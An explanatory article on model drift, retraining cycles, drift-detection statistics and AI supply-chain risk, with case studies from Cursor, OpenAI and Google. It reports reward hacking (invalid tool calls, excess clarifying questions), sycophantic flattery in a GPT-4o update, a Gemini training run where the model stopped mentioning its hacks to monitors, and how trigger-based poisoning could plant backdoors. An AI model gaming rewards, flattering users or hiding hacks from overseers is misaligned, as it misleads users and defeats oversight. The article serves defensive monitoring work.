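# Model drift, backdoors introduced through retraining, and continuous monitoring of the AI supply chain

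## How a deployed model is updated, and what can change

Model drift is any change over time in how well a deployed AI model works or how it behaves. Some drift happens because the world changes. Customers ask about new products, prices and laws change, and a model trained on last year's data gives outdated answers. Other drift happens because the people who run the system retrain the model on newer data, rebuild it on a newer base model, rewrite its instructions or serve it through different software. They make these updates mostly to keep up with the world, but any update can also change the model's behaviour in ways they didn't intend.

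An update also gives an attacker an opportunity, because it takes in material from elsewhere. The AI supply chain is everything from outside or upstream that goes into a system: data, base models, code, build tools, hardware and hosting. An attacker who tampers with one of these before an update can leave hidden behaviour in the updated model.

### What training changes

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The numbers inside that function, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

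A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A checkpoint of Cursor's Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an engineer from Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure supplier, explains that each training step changes only some of the weights, and that the difference between one checkpoint and the next can be about twenty times smaller than the model itself. Engineers can list exactly which weights changed, but they have to test the model to find out how its behavior changed.

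Developers can update a model's weights in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on inputs paired with the outputs they want, and the procedure adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to those examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example outputs. The model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Roughly, supervised fine-tuning adds knowledge and reinforcement learning refines behaviour, and most products use both. Developers can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded alongside the base model, which is left unchanged. Although an adapter is a small file, swapping it can change how the whole model behaves.

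### One retraining cycle at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models write and edit programs. Its retraining cycle for the Composer model, a repeated loop of collecting data, training, testing and releasing, is unusually fast and well described. The main account is *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Cursor published on 26 March 2026. It describes the company before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August and later renamed the editor Grok Build, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

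Live training comes last in a longer process. Cursor did not build Composer 2 from nothing: it took Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had released openly, trained it further on large amounts of code, and then ran reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. Simulation has a weakness that matters here. Copying a programmer's computer is fairly easy and copying the programmer is hard. Cursor's research lead also says in the Sequoia Capital interview that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two. Training on real users avoids both problems, and it proceeds like this:

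1. The current checkpoint serves users, and software in the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and condenses them into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of that feedback, and applies the adjustment.
4. Cursor runs the result, a candidate version, through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
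5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and the next round of data comes from that.

The whole loop takes about five hours, so a programmer could use several versions of Composer in one day. Users received these checkpoints through Auto, the setting in which the editor picks the model.

Updates have to be quick because the training method estimates how to change the weights from outputs that the current model produced. Once the weights change, the old outputs come from a model that is no longer in use, and training on them makes it more likely that a behaviour gets pushed past the point where it helps. Each new model therefore has to be deployed quickly to produce fresh data. The tests in step 4 have to fit inside the same five hours as everything else, which leaves little time for a person to examine each candidate at length.

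Somebody has to choose the reward, and the choice shapes the model. The arithmetic is easiest to see in an earlier Cursor system, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that a suggestion should appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

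0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above 25%. Training therefore pushes the model to stay quiet below that line, though nobody ever wrote a rule telling it to. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but the principle is the same. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative rise, the two figures nearly cancel (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01): users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the update mostly removed ones they would have turned down.

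For Composer 1.5, Cursor measured the effect of live training with an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users given the old one. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the post gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The first two measures also seem similar to the feedback that the model trains on. They are decent evidence that live training improves what the reward measures, but weak evidence about anything the reward leaves out, such as whether the code is secure.

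### When the reward goes wrong

Jackson and colleagues openly report two cases of reward hacking, in which training raises a model's score without making it better at the job.

Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Failing a hard task with valid calls therefore brought a negative reward, while making an invalid call brought none. As a result, training produced a model that made invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

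The other case is harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Training shifted it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of that shift is welcome, since a model should ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept pushing Composer in the same direction, and without intervention the rate of editing falls steeply. Cursor caught the shift through monitoring and changed the reward function.

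The post argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are live. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real people trying to get work done notice, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. That seems right for failures that annoy people. It is less convincing for the clarifying questions, because a programmer who receives a sensible-looking question has no particular reason to complain, and the post says that monitoring uncovered the problem. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition stated in the post but not met in either of its two cases.

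### An invented support assistant

In a smaller, hypothetical system with invented figures, an online shop's support assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a week, and the shop retrains it weekly on 200,000 conversations that customers have rated. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would affect about 100 requests a week, and 200 bad conversations would make up 0.1% of a week's training data. A five-hour loop like Cursor's, running without a break, could ship 33 checkpoints in the time the shop takes to ship one.

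Several different things can go wrong with this assistant that people tend to lump together as "drift".

Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, compared with those it was trained or tested on. For example, if the shop starts delivering to Austria, the share of messages in German might rise from 2% to 15%. The correct answer to any given message stays the same, but a much larger share of the assistant's messages is now of a kind it has rarely encountered.

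Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. Suppose a shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. Customers still ask, in the same words, whether they can return shoes they bought three weeks ago, but the right answer has changed from "yes" to "no". A monitor that checks only incoming messages will not detect the change.

Behaviour change is a difference in a system's output for the same input after an update. For example, a shop's assistant might answer a question about returning shoes directly before retraining but ask for an order number first afterwards, even though the customers and the refund policy have not changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single different reply is weak evidence of a change. A better test is to compare how often each type of reply appears over many attempts before and after the update.

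In a retraining cycle, one of these changes easily leads to another. If a week of German messages goes into the training data, the next version may answer English messages a little differently. An assistant that asks more questions also collects different conversations, and the shop trains on those the following week.

### Three layers of a deployed system

A model's behaviour can change without new weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make after release into three layers.

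| Layer | What can change | In the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through further training, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) or quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) | The weekly retraining |
| Surrounding system | The standing instructions or "system prompt", safety classifiers, document retrieval, access to tools, routing between models, the computing budget for each answer, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens | A manager rewrites the instructions about refunds |
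| User-facing surface | Differences between a chat window and the programming interface (API), or a switch of model partway through a session | A long chat moves to a cheaper model halfway through |

The surrounding system is the easiest layer to overlook, but it can substantially affect how a model behaves. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services.

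A model's name also doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed. Developers use the identifier "deepseek-chat" in their code to reach a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The identifier stayed the same while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded those releases in public notes, so an attentive customer could have followed them. A silent update, by contrast, is a change to a deployed system that affects users and is not publicly tied to a named version and date. An unannounced change to a safety classifier can therefore be a silent update even if none of the model's weights change.

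Someone outside the company sees only the combined effect of all three layers. Abraham and Bucknall point out that when a closed service's behaviour changes but the model's name stays the same, an outsider cannot directly tell whether the model changed or something around it did. None of the nine providers they surveyed gives outsiders a way to check that the system now running is the one that was safety-tested.

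### Backdoors, and why an attack can pass for an accident

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a phrase, a name or a style of formatting. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, but it can also make a model worse or more biased whatever the input. A backdoor can also come from a base model or an adapter that somebody has already tampered with, even without any poisoned conversations.

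Suppose that after one retraining the shop's assistant starts granting refunds outside the policy whenever a message mentions a certain kettle. Perhaps the manufacturer recalled the kettle in spring, staff approved every refund, relieved customers gave those conversations top ratings, and the model learned to approve refunds when the kettle was mentioned. Or a fraudster may have deliberately taught the model the same association by feeding the shop rated conversations. Either could leave the model with the same conditional behaviour. A careless edit to the system prompt could also produce the same refunds, so a person who only sends messages and reads the replies cannot tell from the refunds which of these happened.

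Composer's broken tool calls followed much the same pattern. They occurred under a particular condition and arose from training on ordinary use. Nobody at Cursor wanted them, and no attacker was involved. Odd conditional behaviour is therefore not by itself good evidence of an attack. A plausible innocent explanation does not rule out an attack either, because an attacker could use it as cover.

A model's outputs don't show whether someone changed its behavior on purpose. To tell whether the kettle refunds came from an accident or from fraud, the shop needs records of which accounts the conversations came from, when they arrived, who rated them, and every change to the prompt and the software. Without these records, it will probably treat the refunds as a bug and correct the replies. If a fraudster caused them, the accounts will still be open and can supply more conversations for next week's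 training.

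## Measuring drift in production and deciding when to retrain

To find out whether a model is getting worse, its operator has to compare the model's outputs with the right answers, called labels. The timing of those labels determines what the operator can measure.

Some labels arrive almost at once. If the shop's assistant suggests a product, the customer's next click shows whether the suggestion was good, so the shop can plot an hourly error rate. Other labels take weeks or months. Kopanitsa (2026) followed four hospital prediction systems in *Validation is not enough*. Records showed within 24 to 72 hours whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but a confirmed outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Most of the assistant's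 answers never get a label, because nobody checks them.

In the meantime, an operator can estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model is well calibrated, answers that it rates 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time, so 1,000 such answers should contain about 100 errors. The estimate fails under concept drift. When the shop cuts its refund window, the old assistant remains as confident in "yes" as before, so the estimated accuracy stays high while the real accuracy falls. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, instead raise an alert based on disagreement between predictive models, which helps to separate harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. But neither method detects concept drift when the messages stay the same, so somebody has to supply labels or tell the engineers that the policy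 changed.

### Comparing this week's inputs with a reference

Banks check credit-scoring models with the population stability index (PSI). It sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share now, *P*, with its share in a reference sample, *q*, usually the training data:

PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) ln(*P* / *q*), summed over the groups.

Suppose the assistant's training data contained four types of request in equal shares, and this week's traffic does not.

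| Request type | Reference | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Product questions | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Delivery | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Returns | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | | | 0.228 |

Whether 0.228 is an alarm depends on which threshold the shop's engineer uses. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the common banking rule, under which a substantial change starts at 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, classes a change as significant above 0.2. Both thresholds are conventions, and neither is calculated from how much harm a shift does.

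They also aren't adjusted for sample size. With four groups and no real change, chance alone pushes the PSI above roughly 7.8/*m* in one sample in twenty, where *m* is the number of requests. For 30 requests that level is 0.26, enough to set off either alarm. For the shop's million weekly requests it is 0.000008, so a PSI of 0.228 certainly reflects a real change in the mix. The PSI doesn't measure how well the assistant handles the new mix.

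PSI misses changes within a group, such as a shift in returns from wrong sizes to broken kettles, and it misses concept drift entirely. If a group is empty in one of the two samples, the index becomes infinite. Changes in measurement also cause false alarms. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that counts recent enquiries on a customer's file. When a new lender looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign, all customers appear riskier overnight, even though their actual risk hasn't changed.

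The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no groups. It suits quantities with a natural order, such as message length, and measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max |*F*ref(*x*) − *F*now(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of cases with a value of *x* or less. If 60% of reference messages had at most 20 words and only 45% of this week's do, *D* is at least 0.15. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. In big samples, tiny gaps become "significant". du Pisanie and colleagues take 100,000 customers, half of them men, and compare them with 100,000 of whom 50.5% are men. The p-value is 0.15%, which counts as strong evidence of a change that no bank would care about. The PSI for the same shift is 0.0001.

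Two studies of the same public fraud dataset, which has 590,000 transactions, show that drift measures can disagree. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted, yet the model's performance did not consistently fall. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that the population stability index (PSI), a cruder measure, stayed below 0.07 in every window, which is closer to Dasari's performance results. PSI isn't a reliable guide to harm either. *CredWise* (2026) reports a PSI of 0.33 for one feature of a credit model and cautions that this alone does not prove degradation.

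Running the test on many features produces more false alarms. At a 5% significance level, testing 428 features would produce about 21 alarms on average even without drift. Testing features one by one also misses changes in how they combine (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024, *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*). Suppose half of the shop's messages are in German and half concern returns. If language and topic were once unrelated but every German message is now about a return, both shares are still one half, so separate tests would miss the change.

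Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such combinations, and it works on text. First, an embedding model turns each message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings lie close together. MMD then compares the reference messages *x* with the current messages *y*:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 mean *k*(*x*, *y*).

Each of the first two terms is an average over pairs of different messages within one set. The function *k* scores similarity, commonly as exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2γ²), which is 1 for identical points and near 0 for distant ones. If both sets come from the same source, messages resemble their own set no more than the other, and the result is close to zero. To see how large the result can be by chance, the engineer shuffles messages between the sets a few thousand times and recomputes the result after each shuffle.

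The choice of embedding strongly affects which shifts the test detects. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same kind of test can give different results on different representations of the same data. If the embedding captures topic but not tone, the test will miss customers getting angrier. With an embedding that is sensitive to phrasing, it will raise a false alarm when an app update adds a greeting to every message. The scale γ also affects sensitivity. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which uses the statistic to find hallucinations, sets γ from the distances between points in a calibration set. The test can also miss a shift confined to a rare topic, because the statistic averages over all messages.

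### Watching an error rate as it moves

PSI, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD compare two batches. A sequential detector updates its verdict with every new observation. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced a widely used one, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results, for example 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and tries out ways to split the window into an older part of *n*₀ results and a newer part of *n*₁. In its simplest form it declares drift, and drops the older part, when the two error rates differ by more than

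ε = √[ ½ (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) ln(4*n*/δ) ], with *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁.

The setting δ limits false alarms. With δ = 0.002, the value Dasari used, and 1,000 labelled answers in each part, the error rate has to change by about 12 percentage points to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 in each part it has to change by about 4, so a rise from 5% to 8% would still go unnoticed. Practical versions use a tighter threshold, but limiting false alarms always reduces sensitivity to some degree.

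ADWIN therefore catches abrupt changes better than slow ones. In Dasari's simulations with gradual drift, it used only 30% of the retrainings it was allowed, because a slow rise in errors never produced a sharp contrast between the two parts. In the fraud data, only 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, which made the errors so volatile that ADWIN used all its allowed retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. ADWIN also needs labels to measure errors, so it can't detect drift until they arrive.

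### How fast models degrade

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (*Scientific Reports*, 2022), Vela and colleagues paired four types of model with 32 datasets and saw quality fall over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns against treating that figure as the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade. Newer studies are more useful for learning what fails first.

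*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between 2018 and 2024 to study a model that predicts at triage whether a child will be admitted. The researchers measured ranking with the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted child a higher risk than a randomly chosen child who went home. They also added up each day's predicted risks and compared the total with the number of beds needed. For a version they never retrained, AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while the average daily error rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day, so an error of 10.6 beds would make staffing plans unreliable, even though the fall in AUROC might not have raised concern.

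The two measures diverge because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that underestimates every child's risk can still rank the children just as well while predicting far too few beds. In another hospital simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, AUROC was slightly higher over the six simulated years than in training, but the bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.4.

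Both of those studies replayed old records. Kopanitsa examined systems in real use, which the hospital left unchanged for 18 to 24 months, and found much the same order of events. For a system that predicts patient deterioration, AUROC went from 0.82 at validation to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls when predictions are too extreme, went from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. Declining calibration was associated much more strongly with missing and late input data than with changes in patient demographics. This is useful for monitoring because an operator can count empty input fields the same day, without labels. However, the evidence comes from four systems at one organisation and does not establish causation.

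Retraining doesn't always restore the performance lost to drift. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a fraud detector that was weak from the start. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Even the best version retrained on newer data scored only 0.22 in the last period.

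### When another model does the grading

An assistant's reply can't be checked against a single right answer, so companies often use a second language model, the judge, to score replies. If the average score falls, the assistant may have gotten worse, or the judge may have changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates drift in the judge from other causes of changing scores by using an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these replies at regular intervals. Because the replies and human scores never change, any new gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can only come from the judge.

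Monitoring also has to keep false alarms low when results are checked constantly. Li says the usual practice is to rerun a significance test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. Each rerun is another chance of a false alarm, and on one of the study's two datasets the test raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets, at each anchor, that the judge's gap has moved. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the results are checked. A Page-Hinkley detector, which accumulates deviations from the average until they cross a threshold, kept false alarms low after careful calibration but caught a real change of judge model in only 8% of runs on that dataset.

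With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five items, Li's method detected that change in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 on the second dataset. This was the easier test of attribution, because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt instead, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The method needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

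Anchors can't reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can start to disagree with people when the traffic changes, for instance because customers ask about something its instructions never covered. Old anchors contain no such cases, so the remedy is fresh human scores. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a process in which people recheck about 300 outputs a week, with extra weight on new catalogue items. A shop needs both kinds of check, and even then a fault that affects one request in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 random replies.

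### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Retraining is worthwhile when the errors it prevents would cost more than the retraining. For the shop, cutting the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point prevents 1,000 errors a week, but it is hard to know in advance whether retraining will achieve that.

In Dasari's 3,933 simulation runs, retraining on a fixed schedule mostly worked better than retraining in response to alarms. Each policy had a limited number of retrainings. The table gives average accuracy on synthetic data after the drift began, for models that are not updated between retrainings.

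| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up its budget before any drift occurred, while ADWIN often failed to react at all. Alarms did better only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that advantage was not statistically significant. When the model also learned a little from every labelled example, the choice of policy made no practical difference. Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed labels arrive immediately, so the result may not apply to language models. Late labels would probably hurt the alarm-driven policies most.

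Delay can also disrupt a retraining schedule. The shop will miss every other weekly slot if training and release take eight days and only one retraining can run at a time.

Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. Monthly retraining was almost as accurate as weekly and used a quarter of the computing. Retraining every three months did slightly worse than every six, which suggests that it matters where the dates fall relative to events such as the local Covid wave of early 2022. Retraining when performance drops, as well as on a schedule, reduces some of that risk. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a test for drug-resistant bacteria whose developers retrain the model every six months and whenever performance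 drops below preset targets. They deploy the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on recent data.

Retraining is sometimes the wrong response to an alarm. If a broken form starts sending the shop's assistant empty order numbers, the error rate rises just as it would under concept drift, and retraining would teach the assistant to cope with a fault that somebody should repair. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, therefore set three conditions for retraining: a detector signals drift, enough labels have arrived, and the current model has measurably worsened. If there are signs of drift but another condition is not met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. If a retrained version fails in a staged release, or the inputs turn out to be corrupted, the system restores the previous version.

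Sadeghian and colleagues expected this scheme never to do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but it sometimes did. They tested it on 13 data streams, using a score that counts wrong predictions and adds a penalty for each action, such as retraining. Policies that retrained frequently did best when the penalty for retraining was low. At higher penalties, they compared the scheme with scheduled retraining, alarm-driven retraining and no retraining, and it beat all three on four streams. When the penalty for one retraining was no more than that for one wrong prediction, removing the staged release improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. But the score leaves out the damage from a model that has learned an attacker's examples, so this result is a poor reason to skip the staged release in a system that learns from the public.

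### Drift that an attacker produces

Anyone who can send messages to the shop's assistant can influence its drift statistics. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two aims. An attacker can imitate drift when nothing is changing, so that the system retrains on false data, or add contradictory examples during a real change, so that the model adapts slowly or not at all. Either way, false examples that look new also take up data labelers' time. An automatic trigger makes imitation more attractive because it gives the attacker some control over when the model retrains.

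An attacker can also exploit changes that ordinary drift detectors miss. A detector that compares the averages of two time windows misses any change that leaves both averages equal. Hinder and colleagues show that this weakness comes from the choice of windows and that a better statistic does not fix it. Combining detectors with different windows reduces the problem. Learned detectors also have weaknesses, though *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) found that attacks that work on a malware classifier do not always work on the drift detector used alongside it.

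Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector meant to resist poisoning. A small neural network learns to reconstruct recent data, and a change in the trend of its reconstruction errors signals drift. To limit an attacker's influence, the training procedure caps the effect of extreme examples, and the network switches off inputs that look corrupted. On 12 data streams, the detector performed better than five standard ones, and accuracy did not fall sharply even when a quarter of the examples had false labels. However, those labels were flipped at random, and a patient fraudster would attack much more skillfully. The design also assumes that malicious examples are a small and intermittent part of the data. If an attacker supplied them steadily, the detector could come to treat them as normal.

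Even a good drift monitor is a weak defence against small amounts of poisoned data. Suppose the four request types are equally common, and a fraudster places 200 conversations, all about returns, among the 200,000 in the shop's weekly training data. The PSI would rise from zero to about 0.000003.

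## How retraining changes behaviour nobody meant to change

Training data that nobody has tampered with can also change a model in ways its operator didn't want. If a shop retrains its AI assistant to handle returns better, the assistant's answers to product questions may change too, because the same weights produce both.

A little calculus shows why. Let *L* be the model's error on the training examples, and let ∇*L* be the list of how strongly each weight affects that error. One training step changes the weights by −η∇*L*, where η is a small step size. Now take an unrelated question, and let *s* be the probability that the model gives a particular answer to it. The step changes that probability by approximately

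Δ*s* ≈ −η ∇*s* · ∇*L*.

The dot product multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. It is zero if the question and the training examples depend on entirely different weights, or if the positive and negative terms cancel. Neither is likely in a language model, so most training steps slightly change most answers. These changes are usually in different directions, but they add up when thousands of examples shift an answer in the same direction.

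Side effects can also grow from one version to the next, because developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. At OpenAI, a side effect arose and grew this way when a reward meant for one optional feature changed the vocabulary of several models.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across them a few times. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time, since one "little goblin" in an answer does no harm.

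Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one release to the next. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure measures how consistently the reward favoured them, but not by how much.

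OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI found that, during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, although a second training run without the reward would have been a stronger test.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

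1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the outputs that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit, but this doesn't remove it from the weights.

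Anyone who reuses a model's outputs can run into the same problem. Withdrawing a faulty reward does not remove the text already written by models trained with it, so the operator has to find and remove that text before the next training run.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o with a more serious side effect. It made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

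OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

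An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have a share *w* of the total reward, the honest reply earns 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply earns more once *w* passes 2/7, or about 29%. If *w* starts at 20%, the honest reply still earns more after one change that adds five percentage points. Two such changes bring *w* to 30%, and training starts to favour flattery.

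Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures in such tests, and the update had trained the model to do well on those ratings. Cursor's A/B test of Composer had a similar weakness.

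The withdrawal went quickly once OpenAI had recognised the problem:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Friday to Sunday | Monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

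OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't proactively announce the change, and its release notes contained too little detail. It later committed to treating behaviour problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good.

### Google's misplaced penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally damaged this source of evidence. A penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

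Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model. They come from a small training run that produced none of Google's production models. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

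Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's conclusion that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its hacks. It doesn't establish that the penalty increased the hacking itself, because reward hacking can grow during reinforcement learning without one.

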